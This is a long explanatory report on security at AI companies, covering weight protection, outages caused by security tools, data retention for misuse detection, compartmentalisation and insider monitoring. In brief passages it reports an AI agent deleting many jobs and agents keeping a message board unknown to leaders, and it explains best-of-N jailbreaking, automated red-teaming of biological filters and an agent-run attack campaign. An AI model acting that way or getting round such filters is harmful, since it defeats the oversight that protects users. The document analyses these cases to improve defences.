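Much of the waiting happens because a busy person has to review something, and AI can do some of that reviewing. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman writes that the company uses AI to check code changes for vulnerabilities and to examine almost all security alerts before a person sees them. He writes that the aim was to catch real flaws and fix them sooner, since a tool that only produces more findings for people to check would make matters worse. Tuladhar's team had this problem with the scanner that broke its builds.

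AI can also shorten security tests. Anthropic built an AI system that looks for ways around the company's filters for biological weapons questions, and compared it with outside experts competing for rewards. The system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons. It took one to two days, while the human contests took weeks to months. A company that has to finish such tests before a launch could save a good deal of time.

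The same approach might work for access requests. In the waiting-time example, one run in four waited a day. If software could safely approve four out of five of those requests immediately, only one run in 20 would wait, and the slowdown would fall from 100% to 20%. Human approvers would also have fewer requests to read, so they might read them more carefully.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published evidence that AI can safely grant access by itself. OpenAI used GPT-4 to suggest narrower permissions, but people still checked them. An AI approver would be an obvious target, because an attacker could reuse any wording that fooled it. It would also be a poor judge of requests from another copy of itself. It would be sensible to follow Brockman's advice about alerts here too, letting the AI recommend while people decide, then automating only narrow categories where it has proved reliable.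 A person should probably always decide on requests to copy model weights.

Better tools can also remove friction without any AI, as Google's BeyondCorp did for remote work. But tools help much more with waiting than with the other problems Braun described. A faster approval system doesn't let a researcher discuss her idea with a colleague who lacks clearance, or take out data that the company has decided must stay in. Better engineering can't remove these limits, because they are the purpose of the control, but a company can make them less painful by choosing carefully what to restrict.

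Another reply is that security makes up for the delays it causes by winning trust. Amodei argues that responsible practices sometimes attract customers as well as recruits. Braun thought that a government taking charge of advanced AI would prefer to work with a company that already had tight security, and he advised building the infrastructure early.

The argument about governments is stronger than the one about customers, because a state that wants to use a model for defence has an obvious interest in who else can steal it. The evidence about customers is thin. Amodei was writing about responsible practices in general, and he also said that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Large businesses do ask suppliers about security, but they mainly want to know that their own data is safe, and they gain little if the supplier spends another billion dollars protecting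 its weights from a foreign state.

### Who pays first?

*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) is the best-known account of this incentive problem. Ladish accepted that companies have good reasons to protect such valuable property, and he expected those reasons to get them to SL3, and some of them perhaps to SL4, but not to SL5. RAND had suggested that the research needed for SL5 might take five years. Ladish estimated that the whole effort would take about a third of an AI company's budget, but stressed that this was only a rough guess.

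He called the result a "tragedy of the commons", a situation in which each party gains by neglecting something they all depend on. Suppose two equally good companies each have $9 billion a year, and proper security costs $3 billion. If only one pays for it, that company has $6 billion left for research while its rival has $9 billion. If both pay, each has $6 billion. A company that pays alone also protects the public less than it might seem, since a thief can steal the rival's model instead, which may be nearly as good.

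In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), interviewer Rob Wiblin imagined Anthropic locking a model away while less careful rivals carried on. He suggested that after some months the company would have to take the risk or become irrelevant. Nick Joseph of Anthropic replied that there would always be a trade-off between security and productivity, and that the company wouldn't push for zero risk. He hoped that by then the danger would be clear enough to make a much better case for a general pause.

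Anthropic's loosening of its policy in February 2026 was closer to Wiblin's prediction than to Joseph's hope.

Many AI employees say competition makes it hard for a company to slow down alone for any reason. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement signed by 1,386 of them, described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for setting a common pace. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing consensus that no company could risk slowing down alone.

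Within months, OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused for a matter of weeks, and neither company collapsed or obviously fell behind its competitors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, though one day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence of what investors think about security. The competitive argument is therefore too strong if it means that any delay would ruin a company's position. It is still a good argument about SL5, because giving up a third of the budget for years is a much larger sacrifice than postponing one training run.

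In the 80,000 Hours compilation, Holden Karnofsky, who has long worked on AI risk, argued that a company has reason to pay for some security even if its rivals don't, because even imperfect protection is useful. If it delays a thief by a few months, the company may have built a better model by the time the old one is stolen. The company that pays gets this benefit, so even a selfish company should be willing to pay, up to the point where security slows its work by more months than it saves.

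Ladish thought only heavy government involvement would get companies to SL5. A government can change their incentives, test defences in ways a hired consultant can't, screen staff more thoroughly and put armed guards on a datacentre. He didn't want the government to take over completely, because state agencies have suffered serious breaches too and he feared giving a government sole control of such a powerful technology. He preferred a partnership but admitted he had no clear plan for one.

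In his essay, Amodei also proposed requiring every frontier company to assess its risks, including security risks, each time it starts training or using a new frontier model internally. This would spread the burden among American companies, but it wouldn't bind Chinese ones, which he thought were rarely more than six to twelve months behind. Security that slowed every American company by a year could use up that lead, but a single theft of the best model's weights could do so much faster.

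## Does security work make AI systems more reliable and more private?

The delays caused by security work would be easier to accept if it also prevented outages and kept users' conversations private. In his 2002 memo, Gates asked for security, reliability and privacy together. Many of the habits that keep attackers out also prevent accidents, but security tools cause outages too, some of them very large. Security staff protect users' privacy when they keep data from thieves, but looking for users who misuse a model gives them a reason to keep and examine more of what everyone types.

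### Work that serves both purposes

In *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), a book by Google engineers, Adkins, Beyer and colleagues explain that reliability and security engineers both prepare for failure, but only security engineers have an opponent. Unlike a failing disk, an attacker may choose the worst moment to strike, and will try something else if the first attempt fails. Much of the preparation is still the same for accidents and attacks.

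A company first needs to know what systems it has. Security staff can't patch a server they have forgotten about, and researchers may not find out which experiments depend on it until it stops working.

Reviewing changes helps because most outages begin with an engineer's deliberate change, roughly 70% according to an earlier Google book, *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). A second person who reads a change may catch a planted backdoor or, far more often, a typing mistake. Google also moved its engineers towards changing live systems only through automated tools that check each action, which limits what a careless employee or an intruder can do. Adkins and colleagues report an estimate that these tools could have prevented or reduced about 13% of the outages Google evaluated. This is a rare attempt to quantify how security work improves reliability, though Google's own staff made the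 judgement in hindsight.

Dividing systems into separate parts limits how far a failure can spread. If a research cluster has ten sections with separate permissions, a stolen account gives access to only one section, and a faulty script can delete jobs only in the section where it runs. An Anthropic agent accidentally deleted a large number of jobs in 2026. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage, just as they would limit the damage from deliberate sabotage.

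Engineers also need a way to return to an earlier version. A saved checkpoint can rescue a training run from doctored data or a broken chip. But reliability and security can conflict here, because the earlier version of a program may contain the flaw that the new one fixed. Adkins and colleagues therefore recommend that a system refuse to return to any version older than a set minimum. Spare copies also protect against loss, but both they and old checkpoints give a thief more to steal.

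Practising for emergencies helps with both faults and attacks because responders often can't tell at first which they have, as with OpenAI's outage in July 2026. But the right response can differ. In an ordinary outage, it makes sense to call in anyone who might help and discuss the problem openly. During a break-in, the intruder may be reading the staff's messages, so a small group should handle it. A team that has only practised for outages may discuss a break-in too openly and warn the attacker.

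Most of these measures work best when software applies them to every change. That fits DORA's finding that security practices were associated with better software delivery only in teams that already tested their changes automatically.

### Two side effects at Anthropic

The first documented example at an AI company is Anthropic's egress limits. To set one, engineers have to know what data normally leaves the network, which programs send it and where it goes. Anthropic called the limits "a forcing function" for understanding and controlling these flows, and said in 2025 that the work had improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

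The company did not claim that the work had prevented outages, so the benefit to reliability is an inference, though a reasonable one. Suppose a nightly job copies test results to a server that belonged to someone who has since left. Nobody maintains the server, and when it fails, the team's charts stop updating and nobody knows why. An engineer who had mapped the outgoing traffic would have found the connection before the failure and asked who needed it.

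The other example is more direct. A model produces its answers as tokens, which pass through several programs on the way to the user. Anthropic wanted to be sure that nobody could alter the tokens along the way, so it began signing them. The sending program uses a secret key to compute a short code from the tokens, and the receiving program checks that the code matches. The check fails if even one token has changed.

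By October 2026, Anthropic was signing all its internal token traffic, and the checks had caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". The checks were meant to catch attackers, but they work equally well against accidents because they detect that tokens have changed, regardless of the cause. Ordinary monitoring could easily miss such a fault, since an answer with one wrong word can still look normal.

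One harmless glitch is weak evidence for a large benefit. Signing also can't show that the tokens were correct when they were generated. In August 2025, a configuration error made some of Anthropic's servers put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the servers would presumably have signed those characters like any others.

Privacy and reliability also conflicted in that episode. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic wrote that its privacy and security controls limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The limits protected users but kept engineers from examining the faulty answers they needed to reproduce the bugs.

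### When a security tool causes the outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, its software that watches computers for signs of attack. Without any attacker involved, the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals and banks lost systems they needed.

Falcon runs in the innermost part of Windows, where it can monitor what malicious programs are doing. A crash there takes down the whole computer. The update was a small file describing new attack techniques to look for. CrowdStrike later found that the file made Falcon check a 21st piece of information when the program supplied only 20, so Falcon read a part of memory it shouldn't have and crashed.

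CrowdStrike released new versions of the program in stages, but sent these small files to everyone at once because customers want protection from a new attack quickly. It withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then, many machines were crashing every time they started and couldn't download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. If the disk was encrypted, they often also needed a recovery key, so one security measure slowed the repair of damage caused by another.

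If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed and waited ten minutes, only about 85,000 would have crashed. The other 99% would have gone without the new protection for ten minutes.

AI companies have had the same problem. On 18 November 2025, a failure at Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, took ChatGPT and OpenAI's video app Sora offline and reportedly disrupted Claude, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline* (2025).

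An attempt to improve security crashed the software that handled Cloudflare's web traffic. Cloudflare (2025) explained that its engineers were changing a database to check each user's own permissions instead of relying on a shared account, a step towards least privilege. The change let users see information about more tables. An old program retrieved a list of columns from the database without specifying which tables to include, so it began to get duplicates. The program used the list to build a file for Cloudflare's bot filter, which estimates whether a visitor is a person or a program. The file normally held about 60 entries, and the filter could accept up to 200. The duplicates pushed the file past that limit, and the traffic software crashed.

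A program rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first only some of the database servers had the new permissions, so the network kept failing and recovering. This made engineers suspect an attack. Cloudflare's status page also happened to go down, although it was hosted elsewhere. The engineers restored an earlier version of the file, and most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the first errors.

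Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare had another outage that began with security work. Engineers were hurrying to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites, and changed a setting in a tool their security analysts used. Cloudflare said the incident exposed a serious gap, because new software had to pass several checks before handling traffic worldwide, but changes to settings did not. CrowdStrike had also treated programs differently from the files that control them. People at both companies had decided that security updates were too urgent for the normal precautions.

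By May 2026, Cloudflare had finished the changes it thought would have prevented both outages, including safer ways of changing settings and new rules for emergency access.

AI companies also run this kind of software. Anthropic's laptops have software that watches for attacks and a list of approved programs, so one bad update could stop every researcher from working at once. When people can't work normally, they improvise. After the November outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for companies to ask themselves, including whether staff had moved work to personal devices or signed up for unapproved services, and whether anyone planned to undo this. If such workarounds remain after an outage caused by a security tool, they can make the company less secure.

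### Lock everyone out or let everyone in?

When a security check stops working, the system can refuse everyone, which engineers call failing closed, or let everyone through, which they call failing open.

During Cloudflare's November outage, its newer software returned an error page to anyone whose request depended on the bot filter. The older software kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, as if they were all bots, so websites that used the scores to block bots turned away real people. Sites that didn't use the scores were unaffected. Many people also couldn't log in to Cloudflare's control panel, because the login page relied on a check that had failed. By Cloudflare's account, its security systems also kept some of its own staff from the tools they needed to fix the two outages.

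Adkins and colleagues describe a similar incident at Google in 2012, when a burst of requests overwhelmed the company's internal password manager. Restarting it required a smart card from a safe, but the combination to the safe in Australia was stored in the password manager, so the engineers there drilled it open. A colleague in California remembered the combination to another safe, but the service still wouldn't start. The engineers finally realised that the card was in the reader the wrong way round. The design was secure, but nobody had practised using it in an emergency.

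Failing open is dangerous when attackers can cause the failure. If a system drops its checks when it is overloaded, an attacker can bypass them by overloading it. A fire door should fail open because people could die behind it, but the approval system for model weights should fail closed, since the worst likely result is that some researchers lose an afternoon of work.

The filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is a harder case. If it fails closed, millions of people lose a service because of an unrelated fault, while failing open lets through anyone who has been waiting for a gap. The company could send requests to a less capable model until the filter works again, or keep using the last working version of the filter, much as Cloudflare's engineers did by hand when they restored the earlier file.

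Failing open is also much easier to overlook. Users complain within minutes if a system locks them out, but nobody complains that a filter isn't stopping them. Anthropic's biological filters were off for its outside contractors for nearly a year before the company noticed. Engineers who spend their time answering complaints will therefore tend to fix lockouts first, unless the company sets alarms for filters that stop working.

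### One approver or three?

Requiring approvals can make a system less reliable, because the approver may be unavailable. Suppose an engineer needs a second person's permission to restart a failed service, and her only approver is available 90% of the time. She can't restart the service during the other 10%, or 876 hours a year.

If any one of three people can approve, she is stuck only when all three are away. If their absences are independent, this happens 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of the time, or 0.1%, which is about nine hours a year.

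But absences are seldom independent. The three may live in the same time zone, attend the same conference or rely on the same messaging system. Suppose each is still away 10% of the time, but a shared cause makes all three unavailable 2% of the time. Someone is then available only about 97.9% of the time, and the engineer is stuck for about 180 hours a year. Adding a fourth approver would help little if that person goes to the same conference, but much more if they live on another continent.

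More approvers also give an attacker more people to fool. The table assumes that each approver wrongly accepts 5% of fake requests, and that an attacker can ask everyone on the list without any refusal raising an alarm.

| Rule | Enough approvers available | Fake request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One named person | 90% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 14.3% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 0.7% |
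| Two named people, both required | 81% | 0.25% |

Letting any one of three people approve a request nearly triples an attacker's chances compared with relying on one person. Requiring two of the three to approve is more secure and more reliable than relying on one person, but it takes more of people's time. A company that lets any one of the three approve can improve security with little effort by telling all the approvers when one of them refuses a request.

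Many companies also have an emergency route, often called "break glass", that lets an engineer act alone. Using it sets off an alarm, and someone reviews the action afterwards. Two-party control then no longer prevents misuse, but the alarm and review make misuse hard to hide. This tradeoff is usually acceptable for restarting a service but not for copying model weights, because a review can't recover stolen weights.

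### How security protects users' data

Ordinary security work protects users' conversations well. Least privilege limits how many employees can open them. Access logs record who does, which discourages snooping and helps investigators. Encryption makes a stolen disk unreadable without the key.

Deleting data protects it better than any of these, since nobody can steal deleted data. If a customer sends 10,000 prompts a day and the company keeps them for 30 days, a thief who breaks in will find 300,000. The thief will find only 10,000 if the company deletes them after a day, but 3.65 million after a year if it never deletes them.

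Some companies now use hardware to keep even their own staff from seeing users' requests. With Private Cloud Compute, which Apple announced in 2024, an iPhone sends a request to Apple's servers only after checking that they are running software Apple has published for outsiders to inspect. The request travels encrypted, and the server deletes it after answering. Apple gave its engineers no way to log in to a running server. Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025.

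This takes least privilege almost to its limit. Engineers can't open a failed request to see what went wrong, so they have to decide in advance which measurements may leave the server. Anthropic's engineers had a milder version of this problem with their 2025 bugs.

### Why catching misuse takes more data

All these protections are for cases where the threat is someone trying to get at users' data. But when the threat is a user, security staff want to see what users are doing, and short data retention protects the attacker as well as everyone else.

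A company can check each request as it arrives and then delete it. This catches someone who openly asks for help with a crime, but not someone who spreads the work across conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. A person might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. A security professional might ask any of these questions at work.

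Another example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 500 succeeds is about 92%. A system that doesn't keep past requests can't detect this pattern, which is immediately obvious to anyone who can compare them.

Some real attacks span many requests. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations, which Anthropic documented in September 2026. An AI agent assigned tasks to other agents and kept stolen passwords from one session to the next.

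How long a company stores conversations also matters. If it deletes them after 30 days and an attacker carries out five steps a week apart, software can compare all five. If the steps are ten days apart, the first will be deleted before the last arrives. A longer period would catch this attacker, but the company would also hold more of everyone else's conversations. A sufficiently patient attacker can outlast any period, so security can be used to justify almost any amount of storage. The company therefore has to set a limit for some other reason.

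### Anthropic's retention rule

Before June 2026, some of Anthropic's business customers had zero data retention, an agreement that the company would not keep their prompts or the model's answers. Even under this agreement, Anthropic kept files uploaded through its file service until customers deleted them, and some features stored data for up to 24 hours.

Early in the year, Anthropic set a goal in its safety roadmap to write an internal report on how different retention rules could improve its safeguards. Staff sent the report to the company's leaders on 29 March, and Anthropic promised to either publish a new goal within six weeks or announce that it wouldn't. On 5 May it decided not to publish one, saying it was already working on a major project to change retention for some future models and that internal processes would move the work along well enough without a public deadline.

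They evidently did, because the new rule took effect five weeks later. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company would keep prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, starting with Mythos 5 and Fable 5, even for customers with zero-retention arrangements. People with personal accounts saw no change, since Anthropic already kept their conversations.

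Anthropic applied the usual protections to the data. By default, no employee could read a stored conversation. If software flagged one as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers could open it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each time they did. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless it had been flagged or the law required the company to keep it. These controls made the new rule less intrusive, but customers still had to trust Anthropic with data it had previously promised not to hold.

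Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models under the data retention requirement, and that Microsoft had restricted their use by its own staff. In its August risk report, which Axios quotes, Anthropic called the requirement essential for catching sophisticated attacks but predicted that it would be unpopular and "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't adopt it too.

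About a week later OpenAI announced that it would offer zero retention for its most advanced models. On 1 September Anthropic announced an alternative, designed with more than 100 customers and described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. A customer can store its conversations in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of them for signs of serious misuse or stolen passwords and sends any warnings to the customer's security staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read anything.

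This improves on both earlier choices. The software can still compare requests over time, but a thief who breaks into Anthropic's systems won't find the conversations there. It also leaves the decision to people who know the business. A bank's staff can tell whether an employee was testing the bank's defences or attacking them, and they may already have legal permission to see the material.

A company will welcome a warning that its passwords have been stolen, but may ignore a warning if the company itself or its security chief is misusing the model. The announcement doesn't explain how Anthropic would learn of such misuse, though it would presumably be rarer among large, regulated businesses.

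The system wasn't ready in September, so Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention in the meantime. Weeks after calling the stored data essential, it agreed to do without it for some of its largest customers. In effect, Anthropic accepted the risk and made an exception for them. This may have been sensible, because the filters that check each request still applied and Anthropic could withdraw the arrangement. But the commercial pressure had changed since August, while the threat had not become smaller.

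A public test version of the new system followed in November. Pogorelec reports that its warnings contain no prompts or answers, and that customers can send them to the software they already use to track security alerts.

According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the 30-day rule is still the default for all six listed models, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic added on 9 November. The title of Willing's article wrongly suggests that Anthropic has dropped the rule. Eligible customers can still get temporary zero retention for the Fable models until they move to the new system, but only for their own internal business applications.

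### What OpenAI keeps

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API use by businesses and developers for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if it is reasonably necessary to protect someone from harm. The logs may include prompts and answers. Customers can apply for zero retention.

OpenAI's answer to attacks that span many requests is Private Safety Processing, which resembles Anthropic's system. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) says that software looks for patterns across a customer's interactions while the content stays in storage the customer controls. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only the type and severity of the activity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI can therefore respond when the customer is responsible for the misuse, though its staff would have to act without seeing the evidence.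 A customer who thinks the software is wrong can choose to share the conversation in an appeal.

| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | Whether the AI company's staff can read them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's default for its most capable models | With Anthropic or a cloud partner for at least 30 days | A few approved reviewers, for example after a warning |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | In the customer's own cloud account | No |
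| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | No, except for images that may show child sexual abuse |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | With OpenAI, encrypted | Only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | OpenAI may keep what its software flags | Yes, if flagged |

OpenAI's promise of zero retention is also conditional. The company reserves the right to move particular customers to Private Retention or Safety Retention for particular models, after notifying them in writing. It limits Safety Retention to cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Anthropic began with a rule for everyone and then made exceptions, so in practice the two companies now offer large customers much the same thing.

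Both systems also depend on software that can read the conversations. Customer-held keys stop employees from browsing them, but the customer still has to trust that the monitoring program reports only what the company says it reports. Publishing this software for inspection, as Apple does with its own, would help, though attackers could also study the misuse detector.

People with personal accounts get none of these choices. Axios reported that OpenAI's new system was for eligible businesses and developers and did not change the settings for free and subscription users. Someone who asks a chatbot about an illness lacks the bargaining power of banks, which could refuse to buy a model until the company found a more private way to monitor it.

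Automation may eventually improve users' privacy a little. Anthropic aims to have a system by 1 January 2027 that can investigate attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with some of its products. Fewer employees would then need to read users' conversations, although software would compare more of them.

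## What do secrecy and monitoring do to trust among staff?

A company that searches its customers' conversations for signs of misuse also has reasons to monitor its staff and to keep some of them from knowing what others are working on. Both practices affect how much researchers trust each other and their managers, because researchers used to open colleagues' files and argue about unfinished ideas with whoever was nearby.

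### OpenAI's tents

In July 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing several unnamed people close to OpenAI, that the company had begun "tenting" its projects. According to SiliconANGLE's summary of the report, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), only people cleared for a project could see its code and data or discuss it with the team. OpenAI had worked this way on o1, a model developed in 2024 that reasons through a problem before answering. McKay adds, in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, that only staff cleared for o1 could talk about it in shared office space.

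Some people found this very hard to work with. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one told the newspaper. The same person said that OpenAI later gave more people access to only the parts of a project they needed. The first version was less precise than least privilege, because a researcher who needed one result had to be told about the whole project or do without the result.

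OpenAI denied that it was responding to a particular breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*. But OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* says the clampdown began in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Tents can't prevent distillation, because any customer can collect a model's answers. If DeepSeek's release did hasten the tents, OpenAI was reacting to a general fear of being copied rather than preventing the kind of copying it had complained about.

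All of this comes from one newspaper's anonymous sources. Nobody has published how many people worked in tents or how much time they lost by doing so.

### What a research team loses

Under secrecy, two teams may run the same expensive experiment because neither knows that the other has tried it. Failed experiments are especially likely to stay within the team that ran them. Secrecy also leaves fewer people to criticize each idea.

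The atomic bomb project of the Second World War provides some evidence. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know only what the job required. The physicist Richard Feynman later recalled that a group of young technicians at the Los Alamos laboratory ran calculations on punched-card machines without being told what the numbers were for. After Feynman got permission to explain, they worked nights and invented better methods. They had solved three problems in the first nine months, and they solved nine more in the next three months. Feynman told this story decades afterwards and may have embellished it. The group also reorganised how it used the machines, so the explanation alone probably didn't make the work nine times faster.

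In his other, more worrying example, workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plant were storing uranium dissolved in water without knowing that water makes a chain reaction possible with much less uranium. The army had kept this from them because it was secret. Compartmentalisation can hide a danger from the people closest to it. Similarly, the leaders handling OpenAI's July 2026 outage didn't know about the agents' message board.

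During World War II, the US government ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret. The economist Daniel Gross found that the orders kept the inventions hidden, but that later inventors built on them less. His study concerns secrets kept from the public, so it is better evidence about withholding publication than about keeping projects secret from colleagues.

Clearance can also become a mark of status. *Nuclear Rites* (1996), the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson's study of scientists at the Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, describes how getting a clearance worked partly as an initiation into the group. Something similar could easily happen at an AI company, where the most secret project is usually also the most important. People may then seek clearance they don't need, and those left out may conclude that their managers don't trust them. No one has published a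 study of this at an AI company.

### Less publication

A secret project first loses criticism from outside researchers. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it left the model's size, training data and computing used out of the technical report, citing both competition and safety. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying important papers on generative AI by six months. Commercial managers want many of the same secrets kept as security staff do, so security staff aren't solely responsible for the decline in publishing.

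Publishing less may also make staff less willing to disagree with their employer. Researchers use papers to show other employers what they can do. Those whose best work is secret may find it harder to leave, and so may hesitate to argue with the managers who set their pay. This probably matters more for junior staff, because the leading companies already know each other's senior researchers.

### Ideas that leave in conversation

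The case for tents is that people can steal ideas without opening a file. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took details of its designs from a forum where employees discussed their latest work, which made the forum useful to both staff and the hacker. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint from the New York Times, the hacker never reached the systems where the company builds its AI.

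On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a conference-room television and concealed in toilet paper. The FBI arrested one of the company's engineers, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI had no sign that he had wrongly accessed model weights, source code or customer data. Limits on outbound data would not have detected the recorder, but restricting discussion of a project to approved staff at least limits what people say in the room. The engineer has not stood trial, and the complaint does not give an alleged motive.

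Los Alamos supports this side of the argument too. Its director, Robert Oppenheimer, resisted Groves's rule inside the laboratory and held weekly meetings where scientists from different divisions discussed the whole problem. The openness probably helped them finish sooner, but it also helped Klaus Fuchs, one of those scientists, who passed the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

A rough calculation shows why it matters how many people are cleared to know about an idea. Suppose that each person has a 2% chance of spotting a particular flaw in it and a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others.

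| People cleared | Someone spots the flaw | Someone leaks the idea within a year |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 26% | 1.5% |
| 50 | 64% | 4.9% |
| 200 | 98% | 18% |

Going from 15 people to 50 raises the chance of catching the flaw by 38 percentage points and the chance of a leak by about three. Going from 50 to 200 raises the chance of catching it by slightly less than 38 points and the chance of a leak by 13. These numbers are invented, and colleagues tend to share blind spots, but the first few extra critics should generally help the most, while each extra person adds about the same risk. OpenAI's looser tents therefore look like an improvement on both the original tents and the open forum. A company can do better still by choosing critics for their knowledge instead of their rank.

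### Whom to suspect

Prosecutors have won one clear conviction for stealing AI secrets from a leading company. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded more than 2,000 pages about the company's AI chips and data centres to his personal account, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Meanwhile, he was secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he was founding. He downloaded the files to his own computer and then resigned in December 2023.

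In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that he intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (The Standard, *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The theft convictions stood, and he was sentenced to one day less than a year (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*).

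The state connection has also looked weak so far in the OpenAI case. In November a judge granted the engineer, a Saudi national, $1 million bail, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The bail ruling did not decide whether he is guilty. Prosecutors have since asked the court to revoke the bond because they think he might flee, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

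Lawsuits between companies are weaker evidence of theft. In June, a judge dismissed xAI's trade secret case against OpenAI for good (Chen, 2026, *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*). xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used secrets from people it had hired, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*. Apple sued OpenAI and two former Apple employees the following month, but over consumer hardware secrets.

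These cases justify watching for large uploads and strange devices, but not suspecting colleagues because of where they were born, which would be unfair to nearly all of them and would miss thieves from anywhere else. The Star points out that OpenAI can't legally refuse to hire people because of their nationality, and Matt Knight, then the company's head of security, said it needed "the best and brightest minds". A security team that talks constantly about one foreign government can still make people from that country feel like suspects, and they may be less willing to report a mistake as a result.

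### "Eyes on everything"

Anthropic plans much broader monitoring. By 1 January 2027, it aims to move towards what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, with central records of all its critical AI development work. AI would search these records for security threats and "concerning behavior by insiders (both human and AI)". Anthropic says it wants to prevent the theft or sabotage of its models, ensure they follow its constitution, and detect any attempt by insiders, outside attackers or the models to manipulate training.

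Monitoring models and people together makes sense because their work is hard to separate. If an agent changes a training file, an investigator needs to know whether an employee told it to, an attacker had taken over the employee's account, or the agent acted on its own. Anthropic lacked the records to answer such questions fully when one of its agents deleted a large number of jobs.

Better records would probably have exposed Ding sooner, since he spent almost a year uploading documents to a personal account. The recorder would have been harder to detect that way. According to the criminal complaint, the engineer had repeatedly asked a productivity tool about meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars, but anyone organising meetings might ask the same questions. After finding the device, OpenAI used its models and camera footage to work out who had planted it.

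Monitoring may benefit honest employees, because good access records can clear them. When secrets leak from a team of 40 and nobody knows how, all 40 are suspects. Monitoring might also let a company keep more projects open, since it can track who reads a document instead of hiding it from most staff. But it can't track corridor conversations, so monitoring can replace only some restrictions on who knows about a project.

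### How people respond to monitoring

In 2022 the psychologist Daniel Ravid and colleagues combined 94 samples from ordinary workplaces, covering more than 23,000 workers. They found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, and some evidence that it increased stress. Workers had better attitudes when employers monitored openly and less intrusively.

The effect on stress was small, with a correlation of about 0.11, so monitoring accounted for roughly 1% of the differences in stress between workers. Most of these employers were trying to make people work harder, for example by timing their calls, whereas Anthropic wants to catch rare theft or sabotage. Monitoring that did nothing for performance could therefore still be worthwhile for Anthropic. The finding about openness is more useful to an AI company. Anthropic gives all full-time employees the complete version of its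 roadmap, so they at least know what the company intends.

The company hasn't told the public what counts as concerning behaviour, who sees the warnings or how long it keeps the records. Staff will also want to know whether managers can use the records in performance reviews. If an engineer thinks that a search for saboteurs may also reveal her late starts and rude messages, she will probably move her conversations to her own phone, which leaves the company with worse records than before.

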